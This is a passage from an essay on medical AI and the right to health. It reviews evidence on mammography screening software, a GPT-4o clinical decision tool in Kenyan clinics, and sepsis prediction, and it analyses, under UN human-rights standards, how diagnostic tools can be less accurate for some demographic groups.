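Sweden now has good grounds for using this software, but a country with no radiologists does not have the same grounds, because the MASAI trial did not test the software without a radiologist.

The German PRAIM study was much larger but had a weaker design. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For each mammogram, the radiologists chose whether to use software that tagged clearly normal images and raised an alert if they had cleared an image it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. They called back almost the same share of women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without.

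However, the radiologists did not choose between viewers at random. Some used the new viewer for images tagged as normal and then switched back to their usual one for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. More of the suspicious images therefore ended up in the group without AI, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the groups to make them comparable. Before weighting, radiologists had called back 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other. After weighting, the AI group had the lower rate. When the researchers ran the same analysis on a sham intervention, which should have no effect, they found almost none. The adjustment is probably sound, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary.

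PRAIM also gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which never spread, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers raised this concern and did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

Colbert, Druga and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI in Health* that Vara, the company that makes the software, co-funded and co-wrote the PRAIM study, and that nobody has independently replicated it. They add that the software was certified in Europe in October 2025 as an independent second reader, largely on the basis of PRAIM. But two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, and the researchers only calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues cite another study, ScreenTrustCAD,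 in which one radiologist plus a program found slightly more cancers than two radiologists and called back fewer women. A ministry that plans to replace a reader should ask for a similar study of the product it is buying.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Evidence of benefit is much harder to get in primary care, which covers everything from coughs to heart defects, than in breast screening, a narrow task with a clear answer. The best evidence there comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, see patients without a doctor. During a visit, its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

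*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed notes from the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

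Most of the people who wrote the study worked for Penda or OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. A more basic problem is that the reviewers could judge only what the officers had written down. The tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could still have been due to chance. The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per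 1,000 patients to one more. The tool again improved the notes, with clearly higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The language model cost four US cents per patient.

So the tool improved the record of care, but any improvement in patients' health was too small for a trial of this size to detect. The result rules out a large benefit within two weeks, but not a small one or one that takes longer to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Catching it could change the child's life without affecting a two-week count of treatment failures. One story doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody collects stories about warnings that misled an officer.

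Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. It would be unreasonable to read General Comment 14 as requiring a study that large before every purchase. A sensible reading would require more evidence as the risk grows, so a cheap tool that leaves the decision to a clinician would need less than a program that sends patients home by itself. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer one might do better, but it can help patients only if clinicians act on its advice.

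### When the patients or the machines are different

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a program in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Researchers usually grade such programs by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The independent test that Sánchez reviews found an AUC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that others ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence of how well the program would work at another.

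Dataset shift may have been only part of the problem. The program counted antibiotics among its warning signs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one reason for the poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, along with limited ability to generalise to new hospitals. Outside testing was valuable because it exposed the weakness, whatever the cause.

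The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, is much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely have used the other's. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The results also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and a hospital would need another way to find them.

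Changing the machine can be enough to cause dataset shift. A screening programme in eastern Switzerland used mammography machines from three manufacturers. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial software product, already certified for sale in Europe, on 22,673 of the programme's stored images. They first applied a single threshold to all the machines and then the best threshold for each.

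| Machine | Images flagged, single threshold | Sensitivity, single threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Sensitivity of radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

With a single threshold for all machines, the program missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machine, and with a threshold set for that machine it still missed almost a quarter. A manager at the company told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain this. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, so the true share found at the single threshold could be anywhere from 48 to 81 per cent. The researchers also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same images, which tends to make a program look more accurate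 than it is. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a better method, used in England. The developer set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each screening centre, and the researchers then removed those women from the data before testing.

The ministry with the tuberculosis software could do something similar. If about one in ten patients with a cough has tuberculosis, 1,000 such patients would include about 100 with the disease. If the software flagged 80 of them, the ministry could be fairly confident that its true sensitivity was between 71 and 87 per cent. Everyone would need a sputum test, including the people the software cleared, or the ministry would not know how many cases it had missed. At the $10.51 per laboratory test that the campaign in South Africa and Lesotho paid, 1,000 tests would cost about $10,500, plus staff and transport.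 This is not much for a national programme, and the ministry could have the answer before signing the contract.

A tool that does well in its first test may perform differently later, because both hospitals and software change. *Validation is not enough* notes that hospitals change how they work and how they record it, so past results may describe conditions that no longer hold. During the 20 months of PRAIM, the manufacturer updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the newer of two versions of a mammography program gave its top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. That is an improvement, but in a programme like MASAI, where the top score sends an image to a second radiologist,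 any such change also affects whose images get a second reading and how much work radiologists have. After an update, a ministry should at least run the new version on the stored images from its first test.

Some monitoring costs almost nothing. In the Swiss data, the program flagged 5 per cent of the images from one machine and more than 22 per cent from each of the others. Counting the flags from each machine would have shown within weeks that something was wrong, before anyone knew which women had cancer. A low count might also mean healthier patients, so the ministry would have to look further. Counting flags will not reveal every fault, so a ministry also needs to send a random sample of cleared patients for the confirmatory test, and someone other than the seller should review the results. Colbert and colleagues found that Vara evaluates its program in-house, with no independent audit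 trail.

### How software changes clinicians' judgement

Paragraph 12(d) requires skilled staff as well as good equipment, and some evidence suggests that the equipment can affect how skilled staff are. Sánchez reviews experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the software's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, doctors trained in the uses and limits of AI still followed its mistakes.

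An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when an officer asked for it. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent) (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). In 67 of the 115, the officer's final notes included at least some of that advice. The tool also removed or reduced a risk in the officer's own notes in 118 visits, and follow-up found no patient who was harmed by its advice.

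Penda had audited 100 visits itself during early use of the same version and found no harmful advice. By the later panel's standard, its reviewers should have found seven or eight cases. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so they probably set a higher bar for calling advice harmful. In-house audits are better than nothing, but this one would have misled a health ministry.

Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. In the randomised trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as unsafe to any degree in only 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716. Most of those 716 must have been failures to act fully on sound advice. Sánchez describes an experiment on written cases in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, doctors with access to it 76 per cent, and doctors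 without it 74. A state therefore needs evidence of how well its clinicians do when they use the tool, which the seller's accuracy figure does not provide.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. During a colonoscopy, software can point out adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. But a before-and-after study from 2025 found that doctors who had got used to such software did worse without it. They had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent when they worked without it afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a signal to investigate, because the study had no comparison group and something else may have changed, such as the patients or the pressure of work. I would give it no more weight than that, but if the finding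 held up, the consequence would be serious, because doctors have to work without the software when internet connections fail or licences run out.

A little evidence also points in the other direction. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the tool. This may mean that they were learning from it, or only that they had learned what to write to avoid a red signal.

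Design can reduce both risks. In PRAIM the radiologist read the image first, and the alert appeared only if the radiologist had cleared an image that the software rated highly suspicious. Colbert and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this arrangement with less experienced or busier readers, who may defer more to the software. A hospital can also have its staff do some cases without the software and track the results, which would keep them in practice and reveal any loss of skill early.

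### A tool worse than a specialist, where there is no specialist

Suppose the X-ray software finds 80 of every 100 people with tuberculosis and a good radiologist would find 90. In the capital, replacing the radiologist with the software would make care worse. At the rural clinic, an X-ray waits two weeks for someone to read it and may never be read. The argument for accepting the software there is that the ministry should compare it with the care those patients actually get, because a more accurate reading does not help a patient who never receives it. The Committee's wording gives this argument some support, since the Committee reads Article 12(2)(d) as including "equal and timely access" to basic health services, and the software would give these patients a reading sooner.

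Whether the software is better than nothing depends on what happens after the screening. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) observes that poor care can be worse than no care, because it leads to wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment. In the earlier example, the software flagged 107 of 1,000 people without symptoms, and only 8 of those flagged had tuberculosis. If there is a laboratory, the other 99 give a sputum sample and learn that they are well. If there isn't one, and a doctor treats everyone flagged, 99 healthy people take months of strong medicine so that 8 sick people get treated. The software is equally accurate in both cases. People it wrongly clears can also be worse off if they would otherwise have gone to a hospital.

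A ministry can find out which situation it is in by drawing lots to decide which clinics get the software in the first year, then comparing them with the clinics still waiting. Few ministries can equip every clinic at once, so most would have to stagger the rollout anyway. The comparison would also account for the care that patients with "no diagnosis" receive in practice, which often includes a nurse's judgement and some referrals.

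The main objection, which Hendrik Kempt, Nils Freyer and Saskia Nagel examine in *Justice and the Normative Standards of Explainability in Healthcare* (2022), is about fairness between places. Developers mostly build these tools to support experts where they are plentiful, and it is then tempting to relax the requirements where experts are scarce so that people there get at least some care. Their paper is about how far a tool must be able to explain its results, but the worry applies equally to accuracy. An arrangement in which poor districts have software and rich ones have doctors can become permanent, which is the risk behind Mofokeng's caution against divestment. The word "equal" in the Committee's phrase supports this objection.

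Prince and colleagues also hold that the standard of health is no lower in poor countries than in rich ones, or in the countryside than in cities. Requiring every clinic to meet that standard immediately would forbid the rural software and leave patients with nothing, which cannot be the purpose of the right to health. But they also accept that what a state owes depends on its resources. The two positions are consistent if the goal is the same for everyone and states may take different routes and different amounts of time to reach it.

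On that view the software is acceptable as a temporary step, as long as it has a review date. The date alone is a weak safeguard. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, three years after the better version came out, and nothing had forced them to stop. A ministry could write the contract so that the licence ends on the review date unless somebody makes a new case for renewal. It would also need to say in advance what the review will cover, such as missed cases in the sample of cleared patients, the number of radiologists in training and the waiting time for a specialist's opinion.

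The review could also favour the software. In the Thai eye-screening study, the program detected more sight-threatening disease than the retina specialists. If the X-ray software becomes more accurate than the radiologists, the ministry will have to ask why radiologists are still reading the X-rays of patients in the capital.

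## Non-discrimination when a tool is less accurate for some groups

The quality of care may differ between the countryside and the capital because one has software and the other has radiologists. It can also differ between patients diagnosed by the same software if, for example, the software misses disease more often in women than in men, or in one ethnic group than in another. A single accuracy figure for all patients hides this difference.

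### The legal test

Article 2(2) of the Covenant requires states to guarantee its rights "without discrimination of any kind", on grounds including race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, property and birth. Article 3 requires them to ensure men and women an equal right to enjoy those rights. Neither article defines discrimination. The fullest definition is in *General Comment No. 20* (2009), a non-binding interpretation by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

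On that definition, discrimination is any differential treatment, based directly or indirectly on a prohibited ground, that has "the intention or effect" of nullifying or impairing people's enjoyment of a right "on an equal footing". In General Comment 14, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies the same phrase, "intention or effect", to health care. Effect matters more than intention for diagnostic tools, because developers rarely intend their tools to harm a minority.

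The treaty's list of grounds is open because it ends with "other status". The Committee reads those words to include disability, nationality, health status, sexual orientation, gender identity, economic and social situation, place of residence and, in several contexts, age. It also asks states to distribute health facilities evenly in quality as well as number. Relying on diagnostic software in poor districts while rich ones have doctors therefore also raises a question of discrimination. Grounds can combine, as they do for women who belong to an ethnic minority.

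Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable position on grounds such as race or sex. For example, a formula that used race to estimate kidney function gave higher estimates for Black patients than for White patients, which delayed Black patients' referral for transplants, according to *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*. Indirect discrimination comes from laws, policies or practices that "appear neutral at face value" but disproportionately disadvantage a protected group. Most unequal accuracy would be indirect discrimination, because the software applies the same calculation to every image. The Committee also describes systemic discrimination, meaning rules, practices and attitudes that persistently disadvantage some groups and favour others.

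A state can defend a difference in treatment if the justification is reasonable and objective. The aim must be legitimate, and the measure and its effects must be proportionate to that aim. The Committee accepts lack of money as a defence only if the state has made every effort, as a matter of priority, to use all the resources it has to remove the discrimination.

The duty not to discriminate applies immediately, unlike most duties under Article 12. Under Article 2(1), states must work towards full realisation of the Covenant's rights "progressively", but under Article 2(2) they undertake to "guarantee" equal exercise of those rights, with no allowance for time. The difference also has a practical basis, since training radiologists takes years and a large budget, but a state with only ten can still let everyone see them on the same terms. In General Comment 14, the Committee observes that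 many measures against discrimination in health cost very little.

Equal accuracy fits this reasoning less well because it can take time and money to achieve. General Comment 20 requires states to immediately adopt measures to "prevent, diminish and eliminate" discrimination in practice, but "diminish" suggests that a gap may close in stages. General Comment 14 is stricter. The Committee lists non-discriminatory access to health services among the core obligations and says that a state cannot justify failing to meet these under any circumstances. A ministry could reconcile the two comments by treating access to the service as the absolute duty and differences in accuracy within it as open to justification, but this is an inference that the Committee has not drawn.

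### One tool, two groups

In this invented example, a ministry screens 10,000 people for a disease, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, an ethnic minority. Five per cent of each group has the disease. Human readers have been finding 70 per cent of the sick people in each group, and the ministry now replaces the readers with software.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
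| People with the disease | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Found by human readers | 280 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Found by the software | 368 (92%) | 75 (75%) | 443 (88.6%) |
| Missed by the software | 32 (8%) | 25 (25%) | 57 (11.4%) |
| Extra people found | 88 | 5 | 93 |

The seller can truthfully advertise an overall sensitivity of 88.6 per cent, but the software misses sick people in group B three times as often as in group A. Group B makes up a fifth of the people screened but accounts for 25 of the 57 missed cases.

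Ethnic origin is a prohibited ground of discrimination, and using one program with one threshold for everybody is a neutral practice with an unequal effect. On one reading, that makes it indirect discrimination, which the ministry must justify or correct. The words "on an equal footing" require comparing the groups as they are now. Human readers served both groups equally and the software does not, so the ministry created the difference by buying it.

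The other reading emphasizes the words "nullifying or impairing". Nobody's care has become worse, and five more sick people in group B get a diagnosis. If the gap alone were a breach, the ministry could comply by withdrawing the software, and 93 people would go undiagnosed again, including those five. Prince and colleagues argue that states have a duty not to restrict medical AI unnecessarily when it improves care, which supports this reading. However, they also count freedom from discrimination among the duties a state owes regardless of its finances.

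The first reading fits the Committee's definition better, but the second is a more convincing justification. Finding more disease is a legitimate aim, and giving up 93 diagnoses to restore equality would be disproportionate. But the Committee's test covers omissions as well as measures, so the ministry must also show that it could not reasonably have done more for group B.

In this example the ministry could have narrowed the gap, because its human readers could recheck the images from group B that the software cleared. If the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people, it clears 1,735 people in group B, so the readers would have about a sixth of their old workload. If they found 70 per cent of the 25 missed cases, sensitivity for group B would rise to about 92 per cent, the same as for group A. That is optimistic, because images the software misreads are probably harder for people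 too, but finding only nine of the 25 would still raise sensitivity to 84 per cent. A ministry that ignored this option would struggle to defend the gap, though one that never had any readers would have a much better case, at least until it could afford some.

If the human readers had found 80 per cent in both groups, the software would find 48 more people in group A and five fewer in group B. The total would rise from 400 to 443, so a ministry that looked only at totals would see an improvement. But the five people in group B would be worse off than before, so the ministry would need some further justification under either interpretation.

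### What studies find in medical images

Much of the current concern goes back to a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses, not to diagnose them. It automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top few per cent. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with patients' actual health. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and among those at very high risk, the Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses.

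The program predicted the cost of care, a neutral rule that had an unequal effect because health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a buyer who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains the study's finding that Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5 per cent without the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a better target.

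The early landmark study on diagnosis is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained programs on 707,626 chest X-rays of 129,819 patients from three American collections, and measured how often the programs labelled a sick patient's image as showing no disease. In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race and insurance, this error was more common for female, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common for patients in two of these groups at once. In the collection from a research hospital, by contrast, the error was most common for men and people over 80, but the result for the oldest patients rests on very few images.

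The problem persists in newer, more capable programs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a program trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. On 666 images, it matched or outperformed three radiologists at spotting three conditions. But how often it missed them varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists, especially between White men and Black women. A set this small includes few sick patients from some groups, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Still, the result is close to the invented example, in which a tool is more accurate than the human readers overall but serves the groups less equally.

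*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, distinguishes two ways in which a program can be unequal. It may be worse at scoring sick patients above healthy ones in one group. Or it may do this equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores throughout. If both groups share a threshold, the program then flags more patients in the higher-scoring group, finding more disease but also raising more false alarms.

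One study tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two American hospitals. Within either hospital, no model ranked images significantly better for one race than another. But the gap in false alarms between the races with the most and the fewest was statistically significant for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Across all the models, the median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the condition at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. Among patients under 40 in the Boston data, the typical model found a condition in 50 of 100 images of Hispanic patients who had it, compared with 70 of 100 for White patients. It raised false alarms in 13 of 100 images of Hispanic patients without the condition, compared with 28 of 100 for White patients.

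That helps explain the 2021 result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false diagnoses, as one would expect if those groups' scores were lower overall.

The evidence may understate or overstate the gaps. Differences between races in missed disease were not statistically significant within either hospital, but they rest on fewer images than the differences in false alarms, so a real gap could have gone undetected. The same is true of ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues also found no significant difference by skin type in programs for skin cancer, but only 689 of the test images showed the darkest skin types. Some older evidence may overstate the gaps by counting several X-rays of one patient as if they came from different people. When the researchers shuffled patients' races at random, so that no true gap existed, that method still reported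 a significant difference in false alarms about half the time.

Age is a harder problem because in 64 of the 117 models the ranking itself differed between age groups in the same hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, among patients without disease in one image collection, a model correctly cleared 73 per cent of those aged 40 to 64 but only 27 per cent of those who were younger.

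A more accurate diagnostic tool may not have smaller gaps in performance between groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of adapting the same X-ray program. The most accurate version narrowed the gaps for some conditions and widened them for others, so a ministry has to check each condition separately.

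### What studies find in language models

Researchers usually test language models for bias by presenting the same written case several times and changing only the patient's race, sex or name. The largest recent test for pain treatment, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found no bias. It covered 56 cases and 17 models in 24 different set-ups. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings differed by no more than one point out of ten. Earlier researchers had found differences in treatment with GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the models may have improved.

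The result is weaker for strong painkillers. In the first part of the study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids. The cases were short written descriptions, and no clinician had reviewed the six that the researchers wrote themselves. Young and Matthews found a much larger difference between models. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the set-up. A health service that lets each hospital choose its own model could therefore treat identical patients very differently according to where they live, and place of residence is a prohibited ground of discrimination.

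In emergency triage, where staff or software decide who is seen first, the results are less reassuring. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model gave the same case a less urgent score about 2.1 per cent more often when the patient was a woman. Young and Matthews had earlier found that five commercial models changed between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of their triage decisions when only the patient's gender changed. Not all of those changes reflect bias, because language models also change their answers when nothing in the case has changed. In another study they did so between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of the time. That study used different models and tasks, but a change rate of 10 per cent could be mostly noise, while one of 44 per cent probably isn't.

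The same doubt applies to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which adding a demographic description to examination questions changed 20.3 per cent of 5,400 answers. Only software judged the answers, and a changed answer is not always worse. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares ten models on children's triage and concludes that neither greater size nor medical training guarantees less bias.

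Audits mostly test for differences by race and sex, but the Covenant also prohibits discrimination on other grounds. Young and Matthews describe another triage study in which models wrongly changed patients' priority because of a psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use, but not because of race, language or insurance. The Committee names homelessness and the stigma of mental illness in General Comment 20, so a tool that passed a test for race and sex could still discriminate under the Covenant.

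### Where the gaps come from

When a tool is less accurate for some groups, the most familiar explanation is that its training data included too few patients from those groups. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equitable Access to Health Care* attributes misdiagnosed skin conditions to inadequate representation in training data, and cites a World Health Organization warning that tools trained mostly on younger people do worse for older ones.

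Unequal sampling alone doesn't seem to explain the racial gaps in chest X-ray models' errors. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some models on equal numbers of images from each racial category in the first stage and on the ordinary mix in the final stage. These models had a median gap in false alarms of 9.6 points, against 8.9 for models trained on the ordinary mix throughout. This was not a complete test, because the final stage was not balanced. But the gap was about the same, 9.3 points, even in models that had learned nothing in the first stage. It therefore probably comes from the final stage of training, or from differences between the patients and in how hospitals X-rayed them and labelled the images.

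Labels can contain past mistakes. In large collections, software usually extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked how accurately it does this for different groups. If doctors have been missing a disease in group B, the program learns to miss it too. A test against the same records will count those misses as correct answers, so the measured gap may be smaller than the true one. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) offers some evidence against labels as a main cause of the gap. Radiologists disagreed with the labels at similar rates across groups, such as 9.3 per cent for men and 9.6 per cent for White patients. But that check cannot reveal disease that the radiologists also miss.

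Unequal past care can also affect a tool through the choice of what it predicts, as it did when the American program used cost to stand for illness. A diagnostic tool trained to predict which patients doctors sent for a biopsy would have the same weakness, because it would learn who got referred as well as who was ill.

A gap between groups can also come from how staff take the image. Hospitals often X-ray the sickest patients from the front, lying or sitting in bed, and others from behind, standing. If one group is more often X-rayed in bed, a program that scores the two views differently will appear to treat the groups differently. A gap can also reflect another difference between the groups, such as age. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in false alarms by type of insurance in 116 of 117 models, but in only 18 once they compared patients of similar age. The effect on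 poorer patients would still matter legally, but the remedy would have to address age.

### Remedies and what they cost

Better data is the obvious remedy, and the only real one when a program ranks a group's images badly. Collecting it is slow, and somebody has to pay for the images and for reliable diagnoses of them. Removing information about patients' identity from the program is quicker. In a laboratory test, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased most of the traces of sex, race and age that a simple program could read, which reduced the gaps in missed disease between age groups. They used erasure as a tool for analysis and do not offer it as a ready fix.

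If the problem is that one group's scores are lower, changing the threshold for that group is cheaper than retraining the tool. In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold for group B raises the number of sick people found from 75 to 90, and the number of false alarms among its 1,900 healthy members from 190 to 475. The ministry would find 15 more sick people and pay for 300 more laboratory tests, which would cost about $3,150 at the $10.51 per test paid in South Africa and Lesotho. It could hardly plead a lack of resources at that cost, but 285 more healthy people would have the worry and inconvenience of a false alarm.

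Using different thresholds for different ethnic groups treats people differently on a prohibited ground, but General Comment 20 allows it as a special measure to correct inequality in practice. States may take such measures, and sometimes must, if the measures are reasonable, objective and proportionate and end once lasting equality is achieved. The Committee also wants the groups concerned to help choose the measures, which here would mean consulting people in group B about extra tests. Care is needed because the kidney formula's adjustment for race itself delayed treatment.

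Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several practical problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups have too few cases to set a threshold reliably, and combining race, sex and age multiplies the number of thresholds. Racial categories have unclear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. Some of these problems can be avoided by setting separate thresholds for the two X-ray views, which does not require knowing the patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a researcher who reduced a race gap in missed disease this way, but they did not test any change of threshold themselves, so a ministry should try this method on its own patients before relying on it.

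A tool's flags are less often right where a disease is rarer, as in the earlier example of screening people without symptoms. So if a disease is more common in one group than another, no threshold can give an imperfect tool equal sensitivity, equal specificity and equally reliable flags in both groups. A ministry has to decide which of these matters most. For a treatable, infectious disease like tuberculosis, equal sensitivity (missing the same share of cases in each group) seems the best choice, provided a cheap test can correct the false alarms.

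The ministry could also equalise the error rates by making the software worse for group A. If it raised the threshold for group A until the software found only 75 per cent of that group's sick members, as in group B, 68 more people in group A would go undiagnosed and nobody in group B would be better off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt whether worsening a tool for one group to achieve equality is ethically desirable. It also seems unlawful, given the Committee's strong presumption against backward steps and its concern with whether people actually enjoy the right.

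The case is different when group A's loss benefits group B. Suppose the laboratory has no spare capacity, and a slightly higher threshold for group A finds 360 sick people instead of 368 and produces 300 fewer false alarms. That frees 308 tests, enough for the 300 that the lower threshold for group B requires. The software would then find 90 per cent of the sick people in each group, and 450 in total, seven more than before. Eight people in group A would still lose a diagnosis, and they or their families could fairly object. But the ministry could give them a reason, which it could not do if it had made the tool worse for group A without helping group B.

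Equal performance across groups is also a poor reason on its own to choose a product. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) reports that one model showed no significant gap between any of the groups compared but had the lowest median score.

A ministry might instead restrict the software to the patients it works well for. The World Health Organization's tuberculosis recommendation does this by leaving out children under 15. Such a limit is reasonable if nobody has shown that the software works for the excluded group, but the state then owes those patients another way to get a diagnosis. In the invented example, restricting the software to group A would send group B back to human readers, who find 70 per cent. Five more of group B's members would go undiagnosed, and the gap would widen from 17 points to 22.

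### Finding a gap in the first place

A ministry must measure a gap in accuracy before it can correct it. The Committee asks states to monitor with indicators broken down by the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and says that group membership should normally be based on how people identify themselves. In practice, this information is often missing. Of the five large collections of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, only the two from Boston and Stanford recorded race; those from Spain and Vietnam did not. Evidence on race gaps in X-ray software therefore comes mostly from American patients and may not hold for ethnic groups elsewhere.

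Even with the right records, an ordinary test may be too small to measure accuracy for each group. The local trial suggested for the tuberculosis software, with 1,000 coughing patients, would include about 100 people with the disease. If group B made up a fifth of them, it would contribute only 20. If the software found 15 of those 20, its true detection rate for group B could be anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent, so the ministry could not tell a serious gap from a small one. Testing another 800 patients from group B would bring the number of sick people in that group to about 100 and narrow the range to between 66 and 82 per cent. The extra laboratory tests would cost about $8,400, which is small against a national programme's budget, and the Committee expects even poor states to take low-cost measures of this sort.

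Asking patients about their ethnicity has risks, particularly where they have reason to fear what the authorities will do with the answer, and the data need strict protection. A ministry can start with what clinics already record. Age, sex and district are on most forms, and all three can be grounds of discrimination under General Comment 20. Language, an express ground in the treaty, often follows ethnic lines, and a nurse usually knows which language a patient speaks.

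A state also takes a legal risk if it does not check how accurate a tool is for each group. The Committee holds that the authorities should bear the burden of proof when the relevant facts lie wholly within their knowledge. A patient from group B whom the software wrongly cleared cannot learn how often it misses others like her, but the ministry could find out.

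## Acceptability: consent, explanation, privacy and the human clinician

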